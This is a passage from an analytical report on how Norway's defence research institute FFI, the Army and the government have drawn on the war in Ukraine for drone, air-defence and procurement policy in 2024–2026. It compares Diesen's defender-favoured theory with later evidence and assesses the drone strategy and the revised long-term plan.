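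This would reverse the usual roles within a brigade. Artillery now mostly supports the tanks and infantry, but Diesen would build the brigade around the units that deliver long-range fire, and the tanks and infantry would exploit the results. Tanks would probably still take part in the counter-attacks, but in a smaller role, since Diesen thinks that mobility by air may become more important than armoured mobility on the ground. This proposal goes much further than Diesen and colleagues did in 2024, when they found no clear reason to change the basic structure of Norway's land forces.

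The argument that drones favour the defender depends heavily on the premise that an army can see whatever moves and hit whatever it sees. FFI's own swarm experiments give a reason to doubt this. Even without jamming, the drones missed people under trees, left gaps when they recharged and overlooked another swarm. The premise may be largely true on an open Ukrainian plain in clear weather, but much less so in a northern forest in fog.

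Diesen gives defence the advantage because it relies on protection while attack relies on manoeuvre, but also requires the defender to keep moving, which gives up part of that advantage. The argument can still hold if a few vehicles changing position are much harder to find than a battalion assembling for an attack, and less worth a missile. That is plausible, but the defender's advantage then depends on how many vehicles move and how far.

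Diesen adds that events in Ukraine are consistent with the theory. They are, but this is limited evidence for it, because FFI could not establish in 2024 how much weak air forces and poor training had contributed to the stalemate.

### Does the stalemate last?

Other researchers broadly agree with Diesen's description of the battlefield. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI and NATO publish analyses on Russian warfare*, the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) and the NATO Defense College both identified the "transparent battlefield" as the main cause of change in Russian military thinking and found that it had forced a return to attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other out. The NATO college thought that surprise had disappeared, a stronger claim than Diesen's argument requires. Molloy (2026), in *Restructuring Military Forces for Unmanned Warfare*, also sees uncrewed systems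 as changing the basic logic of combat, and argues that Western planners must rethink their forces and command structures.

It is more doubtful whether this condition will last. In another study, which Nordic Defence Sector summarised in *Drones change the conditions in ground combat*, FOI found that a new system could go from design to use in combat within weeks. At that speed, a defender may lose its lead in drones before an army has reorganised around it.

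By October 2025 Ukrainian units had begun to develop new ways of combining tanks, infantry, drones and other arms in an advance, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. In June 2026 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, saw the first effects on the front. According to ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign* (2026), Russian gains were approaching zero, and Ukraine had begun to use limited mechanised manoeuvre again in local fighting. Ukraine had also regained an overall advantage in drones and could disrupt Russian forces far behind the front. Neither army could yet manoeuvre on a large scale.

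This is evidence against the general claim that gathering forces for an attack has become unworkable. It fits Diesen's concept better, since Ukraine first weakened the Russians at long range and then attacked on a small scale, much as Diesen recommends. The Ukrainian case also suggests that the side that controls the drones over the battlefield has the advantage. That will often be the defender, who has had time to prepare, but it can also be the attacker.

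American officers and scholars were having the same argument in the summer of 2026. In July Amos Fox predicted a "death ride" for the US Army's armoured branch, and others wrote rebuttals. Small Wars Journal's *Maneuver Isn’t Dead, Armor Isn’t Obsolete* (2026) took the middle position that modern conditions encourage static warfare but do not make it inevitable. This seems to fit the evidence from Ukraine better than either extreme.

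### The Norwegian Army keeps its tanks

The Norwegian Army addressed the same problem in its new development concept, Hærens våpenskole's *Morgendagens hær* (2025) ("Tomorrow's army"), which took effect on 1 May 2026. Officers from the Army's schools wrote it with FFI and drew on the institute's reports. They agree that, as of 2026, the character of war favours the defender, which benefits Norway because it does not plan to attack anyone. They also write that manoeuvre can no longer be the only theory of victory.

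But they see a serious difficulty for Norway. If Russia takes Norwegian land in a surprise attack and digs in, the Russians become the defenders and gain the advantage. The Army planned around two of FFI's scenarios, a Russian advance to protect the Kola bases and an attack on central Finland, and assumed that both would happen at once in the late 2030s. In each, one of the Army's defining tasks is to break through a prepared Russian line and win back territory. Diesen's short counter-attacks against weakened units would be useful before that line exists, but they are a less obvious answer once the enemy is in the kind of fortifications that Diesen himself regards as the exception to the rule about staying mobile.

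The Army's solution borrows much of the same thinking. Its forces would first find and destroy the enemy's sensors, then use long-range fire against the weapons those sensors guide, and only then break through. Uncrewed aircraft and vehicles would do the most dangerous work. Forskning.no's *Disse robotene skal bryte gjennom fiendens linjer* (2026) reports that Norway and Sweden have tested ground robots and drones together for this role. In the opening phase, the tanks and infantry might even secure space for the long-range weapons, which is close to the reversal that Diesen wanted.

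The officers nevertheless keep the Leopard 2 tank in the force, and argue that uncrewed systems supplement the other arms without replacing any. Halsør and colleagues likewise expected armies to still need mechanised units to take and hold ground. The Army concedes that breaking through prepared lines is becoming steadily harder, so the part of its plan that departs from Diesen may fail.

The Army gives helicopters a more modest role than Diesen's concept would, mainly transport in rear areas, with some support for manoeuvre by air. It also warns its units not to expect close support from fighter aircraft when a war begins, because the air force will be busy with other tasks. The officers call the layer above the troops, where drones, helicopters and low-flying missiles fly, "the near airspace". An enemy that has lost its air force may still use small drones there to great effect. This is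 a serious problem for Diesen's air mobility, since the helicopters would have to fly through that layer.

### The Defence Analysis 2025

FFI finished its next annual analysis on 19 December 2024 and published it on 18 February 2025. By then, all parties in parliament had agreed on a long-term plan for 2025 to 2036 with far more money, so the main question had moved from how much Norway should spend to what it should do first.

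FFI used experience from Ukraine much more than in earlier editions but still lacked answers to several important questions. It advised the armed forces to set aside resources to follow up nearly the same five subjects that Diesen and colleagues had listed the previous September.

FFI wrote in a chapter heading that autonomy and swarms were "here to stay". It said that to learn more about swarms, Norway must develop the technology and test how autonomy works under Norwegian conditions and with Norwegian forces. This is sound advice, and it covers what the simulator left out.

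According to the chapter on air defence, the new plan would close most of the gaps that FFI had identified, with the important exception of layered air defence. Norway's NASAMS system fires advanced medium-range missiles, and parliament had asked for a system that could protect the Oslo area against ballistic missiles. Both use expensive missiles, but the war had shown that an attacker would also send simple long-range drones.

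FFI accepted the argument that a defender should compare the cost of a missile with the damage it prevents, regardless of the incoming drone's price, but only when the defender has to shoot a few times. In a long series of attacks the costs add up, and the defender needs cheap ways to stop cheap threats. FFI therefore recommended several layers of defence that share one picture of the airspace, so that operators can match the weapon to the target. FFI's reasoning is convincing, and cheap interceptors would also ease a problem it had raised in 2024, that simple drones can use up a defender's best missiles.

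On AI, FFI was careful not to predict much, since it thought nobody could know where the field would stand in even three or four years. It expected AI to matter most in three areas:

- intelligence and surveillance, where software can interpret more images from satellites and drones than people have time for;
- cyber security and cyber operations;
- logistics and other support.

AI would also help uncrewed vehicles operate by themselves where communications are poor. Some Norwegian units had long experience with AI, but the forces as a whole lacked expertise and did not manage their data well enough. FFI recommended a plan for building up expertise that the defence sector could draw on when needed.

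The legal question from 2024 remained open. The defence sector had committed to five principles for responsible use of AI, nearly identical to NATO's. About 60 countries had endorsed an international declaration on military AI and autonomy, including every NATO member except Norway. United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, under way since 2013, had not produced a clear consensus. Principles such as lawfulness and reliability are reasonable, but they do not specify whether a person must approve each attack by a swarm.

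FFI's general advice was to get Norway's existing forces working first, then close the gaps in what they can do, and only then add volume. This order ranked the measures by importance and was not necessarily a timetable. FFI thought the plan's greatest weakness was that it gave priority to everything. FFI estimated that the money would not cover the whole plan by 2036, and thought costs were far more likely to exceed its estimate than to fall below it. The forces also lacked officers and could not buy equipment fast enough.

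The order makes good sense for ships and brigades, since a second brigade is of little use if the first has no ammunition, but it is harder to apply to drones. Defences against drones belong in the second step, as part of the gap in air defence. Large stocks of attack drones seem to count as volume and would come last, although much of the value of cheap drones in Ukraine has come from their numbers. The first step also matters for drones, because a swarm would depend on logistics, secure communications and electromagnetic warfare. FFI considered it an understudied problem whether the armed forces would have enough capacity in these three areas.

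## 2025 and 2026: an updated assessment and Norway's defence plans

In 2026, Sverre Diesen updated FFI's September 2024 report in a new report whose English title is *Lessons from the war in Ukraine – an updated picture 2024–2026*. According to *The future of drone defence* (Kvernland-Berg, 2026), Diesen describes how armies now improve autonomous systems in weeks instead of years. This account is second-hand, and the finding suits the case for faster procurement that Kvernland-Berg, a consultant, was making.

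It also differs less from FFI's 2024 assessment than it sounds. FFI wrote that Russia rarely needed more than days or weeks to catch up with a Ukrainian improvement, but it was referring mostly to radio frequencies and jammers. It is more surprising that autonomous systems change at the same speed, since they also need software, training images and testing. If Diesen is right, Norway cannot wait for the technology to settle before buying.

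### Drones that jamming cannot stop

The largest technical change since FFI's 2024 report is that many drones no longer depend on a radio link all the way to the target. According to a summary by PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, describes eight phases of drone development in four years. In this account, drones set off a race in electronic warfare, the fibre-optic drone made that race obsolete in 2024, and machine learning and AI followed in 2025.

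A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it in flight. The pilot's commands and the video travel through the fibre as light, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam or trace back to the pilot. However, the fibre's length limits the drone's range, the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives, and the fibre can snag or break. Norwegian forest would make snagging worse, but fibre has an advantage over radio in Norway's mountains, which block radio signals between a pilot and a low-flying drone.

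The other answer to jamming is automatic guidance in the last stretch of the flight. As a hypothetical example, if a jammer on a vehicle cuts the link at 300 metres and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the software has to steer for about 11 seconds. That is much easier than searching a landscape for something to attack. Automatic guidance does not help if the enemy can jam the whole route, because the pilot will then never find the target.

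In August 2026 Ukraine concluded that Russian drones were using AI to choose the final target. This is one army's description of its enemy's weapons, but if accurate, it would be a bigger step than guidance in the last seconds of flight.

Jamming still has uses, so "obsolete" is too strong a word for it. Artillery shells and drones that fly hundreds of kilometres cannot be guided by cable, and both may still need satellite navigation. Many cheap drones also still use radio. FFI's advice to study resistance to jamming across all the forces therefore still holds, as does its main prediction that weak control links would push both armies towards drones that navigate and attack by themselves.

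Other parts of the 2024 report apply less well today. Diesen and colleagues described a Russian lead in jamming that had removed much of Ukraine's advantage in FPV drones, but that lead matters much less against drones controlled by cable. They also gave jamming as one reason why drones could not replace artillery, though their other reasons still hold.

### The drone strategy of December 2025

The Norwegian government published a drone strategy for the defence sector on 1 December 2025. The English version, the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's *Drone Strategy for the Defence Sector*, was printed in March 2026. This is very probably the "new drone strategy" that Kvernland-Berg discussed in July 2026, because the government also called it new in March and it contains the proposal Kvernland-Berg praised, for test ranges that civilian companies and researchers can use too.

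The strategy has three objectives:

- a better defence against hostile drones;
- more effective use of Norway's own drones;
- an "ecosystem" in which the armed forces, researchers, industry, civilian agencies and allies work together.

The ministry calls the first the most urgent, and concedes that the armed forces can't counter the combined threat from Russian drones as well as they want to. They would first protect their own freedom of action and the areas where allied reinforcements arrive, and then basic national functions, which would leave much of Norway without protection.

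The ministry wants a central function to coordinate this work. It would set priorities across the services, collect and share experience, guide research on military drones and serve as Norway's contact point in NATO. FFI would be one of its partners, along with the services' warfare centres and the Defence University College.

This comes close to the "architect" that Morten Hansbø asked for in 2019. Hansbø also complained that the government's civilian drone strategy had no deadlines and no new money. The new strategy has the same weakness, as the ministry says it leaves deadlines and financial frameworks to the ordinary planning process. The ministry does not say which agency will house the coordinating function or whether the function will control any money. A coordinator without a budget will struggle to set priorities for services that have their own budgets.

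The strategy is more useful on Norwegian conditions. The ministry estimates that small drones in the far north may be available only 40 to 60 per cent of the time in winter, mainly because of icing. Buying more drones would not solve this, since weather that grounds one will usually ground others nearby. An army that relies on drones for both surveillance and strikes could lose both on the same day, so it needs either drones that tolerate ice or older weapons to fall back on. This is a good reason to doubt FFI's high transferability rating for FPV drones, at least in winter.

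The ministry also partly addresses FFI's 2024 request for a legal framework. It promises to clarify questions of international law as early as possible, including the legal review that states must carry out before adopting a new weapon. It says responsibility for decisions will "always clearly rest with a human being", but this leaves open FFI's question of whether a human must approve every use of a weapon. A commander can be responsible for an attack without having approved each target, and the ministry says the division of work between people and machines must depend on the situation.

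Responsibility for dealing with drones is clearer in peacetime, at least on paper. Below the threshold of armed conflict, illegal drone flights are a crime handled by the police, who can ask the armed forces for help. The armed forces handle drones over military areas and violations of Norwegian sovereignty. Responsibility is harder to assign when a drone flies over a power station and nobody knows who sent it, because the flight could be either a crime or an airspace violation. Early detection would help most in such cases, and the government was still reviewing a study of a national detection centre when it wrote the strategy.

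### More money, and one drone purchase fewer

On 27 March 2026 the Norwegian government proposed *Forsvarsløftet* ("The defence boost"), a revision of the long-term plan. It would add 31 billion kroner by 2030 and about 115 billion by 2036, and extend the plan to 2040.

Cost was much of the reason. Many countries were rearming at once, which drove up prices, and early estimates had often been too low. The krone was much weaker than assumed when Norway ordered its fifth and sixth submarines in January 2026. Pay in the armed forces had risen faster than the state's wage settlements allowed for, and old equipment needed more maintenance while new equipment was late. In the Defence Analysis 2025, FFI had warned of overruns, and in its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025*, it wrote that the plan would have to be revised unless the budget grew. The government eventually proposed both more money and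 a revision.

The cancelled drone program in the headline of Breaking Defense's *Norway floats additional $11.8B in defense spending through 2035, cancels drone program* (2026) was a single purchase of large long-range drones for watching the sea, so the cancellation does not mean that Norway was turning away from drones in general. The drone strategy had still listed the purchase among the planned acquisitions. The government dropped it on the Chief of Defence's advice, and expects satellites and a possible arrangement with Britain to do part of the job. This saves money, but a satellite passes over and cannot stay with a ship as a drone can, and a British drone may be busy elsewhere in a crisis.

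The Norwegian government instead gave priority to small drones, autonomy, electronic warfare and space-based communication. In *Government to provide additional NOK 115 billion to strengthen Long-term Defence Plan*, Defence Minister Tore Sandvik cited Ukraine to explain the spending on new technology, electronic warfare and space.

The same proposal would also reduce the defence sector's total research and development budget to pay for what the government considered higher priorities. FFI keeps its basic funding, but the cut is an odd decision less than four months after a strategy that made long-term investment in technology and expertise one of its four priorities. Other countries have less reason to develop drones for Arctic weather, and it is hard to see how Norway will do so with less research money.

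Crewed vehicles remain a large expense. The government asked parliament to approve up to 19.7 billion kroner for about 80 new infantry fighting vehicles, 24 mortar vehicles and the conversion of another 32 vehicles. FFI has listed the long-term relevance of such vehicles among the assumptions that could prove wrong, and the revised plan still depends on it.

The national drone programme is much smaller. In October 2026 the government proposed 100 million kroner to start it in 2027, according to *En avgjørende del av moderne krigføring* (Nordmo, 2026). *Norway's Drones Face an Arctic Test* (Teige, 2026) describes its purpose as coordinating military drone projects and bringing civilian technology into the forces faster. This seems very similar to the coordinating function in the strategy, now with some funding.

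Rizvi (2026) reported in *Forsvaret kan få mye mer penger neste år* that the defence sector as a whole would get nearly 12 billion kroner more in 2027. The programme's 100 million kroner would be less than 1 per cent of that increase. That may be plenty for an office that coordinates and tests, and the services also buy their own drones. But it would not buy drones on anything like Ukraine's scale. By the government's figures, Ukraine has produced nearly two million small attack drones and up to 100,000 long-range ones.

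### Buying early or waiting

Everyone in the Norwegian debate seems to agree that procurement is too slow. Kvernland-Berg argues that the usual models assume long planning horizons and fairly stable technology, so equipment risks being out of date before it is fully in use. Kvernland-Berg proposes bringing soldiers, researchers and companies together to test and improve equipment continuously, and using open standards so that a unit can replace one component without replacing the system. The article's example is Task Force RAPSTONE, a British effort to shorten development cycles for defences against drones.

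The Norwegian Ministry of Defence shares most of this view. It thinks the defence sector can do more within existing procurement rules by using simpler procedures for cheap drones than for large and complex systems. It also wants the sector to act more often as a company's first customer, and to accept that many of these investments will fail.

How many drones to buy now is a harder question. The ministry warns against producing large numbers that may soon be obsolete. It prefers moderate production in peacetime, the capacity to increase it quickly, and a limited emergency stock. This is sensible, but whether it works depends on how long the increase takes.

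As an example with invented numbers, suppose a brigade at war needs 5,000 attack drones a month, and industry makes 1,000 a month in peacetime and needs three months to reach 5,000. If production stays at 1,000 until then, the brigade needs 15,000 drones in the first three months and receives 3,000, so it must have 12,000 in stock when the war begins. If industry can make the change in one month, a stock of 4,000 is enough. Spending on spare production lines and stored parts can therefore replace much of the stock, and parts such as motors and frames probably age more slowly than radios and software.

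The ministry is considering contracts of this kind, in which the state pays for extra production lines and raw materials and the supplier promises to increase output at short notice. Norway already has some such agreements for other equipment. They would be less useful in a surprise attack, which the Army plans for, because the first weeks may decide who holds the ground. Waiting to buy drones would also leave soldiers with few to train with, so they would not know how to use thousands when they arrived. The ministry admits that the forces have only a limited number of small drones and do little testing and training with them. The best reason to buy some drones now, even ones that will soon be outdated, is that people learn from using them.

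The Norwegian government wants the same flexibility in the long-term plan. It proposes setting fewer fixed numbers of units and weapons far in advance, and more goals for what the forces should be able to do. Parliament would still approve the large purchases. The new approach would make it easier to change plans when a weapon goes out of date, but harder for parliament to tell whether the government has delivered what it promised.

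### FFI's trials and its influence on policy

On 27 June 2025 the Military Aviation Authority approved FFI to design and test military drones under a common European set of airworthiness rules, which helps the institute keep up with the pace of change. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Defence, FFI no longer needs the authority's approval for every variant. If developers change a drone every few weeks, an approval process of a few months would take up most of their time, so this exemption may matter more than many of the strategy's broader promises. Norwegian companies can apply for the same status.

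Airspace is another obstacle, as FFI's swarm researchers found in 2024. The government is considering 17 new restricted areas for drone training, which would give drones more flexible access while taking up less airspace than military flying does today. The Army's Land Warfare Centre has also tested Norwegian-made attack drones at the Hengsvann firing range, adding to FFI's work on swarms and the ground robot trials with Sweden.

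FFI's operating income rose by about one billion kroner in 2025, almost entirely because of Ukraine, according to its annual report. Most of the increase was for activities other than research that the state finances through the institute. This work should give FFI's researchers better access to Ukrainian experience than they had in 2024, when they relied on open sources. It also gives the institute a larger stake in the policy it evaluates.

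The Army's drone strategy is the clearest link between FFI's work and a policy. FFI presents the strategy as an example of how it applies lessons from Ukraine, combining them with many years of research on autonomy and AI and close cooperation with civilian industry. This is FFI's own description, but it is plausible, since the Army also wrote its development concept with the institute. The Army has set up a drone programme for reconnaissance and attack.

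The link to the revised long-term plan is weaker. The government refers to the Chief of Defence's advice and to experience from Ukraine, and mentions FFI mainly in connection with research policy. Several of its measures nevertheless resemble what FFI had recommended:

| Government measure | Earlier advice from FFI |
|---|---|
| Counter-drone systems for the air bases at Ørland and Evenes | Protect fighter bases first (2024) |
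| Layered air defence that starts with counter-drone and short-range systems | Add cheap ways to stop cheap threats (2025) |
| Coastal rangers with more autonomous systems, who find targets for long-range fire, and a small number of new sea mines | Defend the coast with missiles, drones, small patrols and mines (2024) |
| Repair of weaknesses before growth in volume | Get existing forces working, close gaps, then add volume (2025) |

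The similarities do not prove that FFI's advice caused the decisions. The last one has a clear alternative explanation, because the Chief of Defence had already recommended much the same order in 2023. Anyone who followed the war could also have concluded that air bases need protection against drones. The coastal measures are the most distinctive match, though the government did not present them as a single concept, and most of the mines will not arrive until the mid-2030s. FFI may well have influenced all of these decisions through the Chief of Defence, who chairs the council that oversees its annual analysis, but public documents show little of such influence.

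Timing is the main evidence linking the national drone programme to FFI's recommendations. The same is true of the "Drone Deal" between Norway and Ukraine, which Defence Matters' *Norway proposes NOK85bn for Ukraine as Drone Deal deepens industrial ties* describes as connecting Ukrainian battlefield technology with Norwegian capital, research and manufacturing. FFI had called for rapid innovation and a national industry that knows the armed forces, and the agreement could help with both. But Norway had other reasons to make it, including arming Ukraine and winning work for Norwegian companies.
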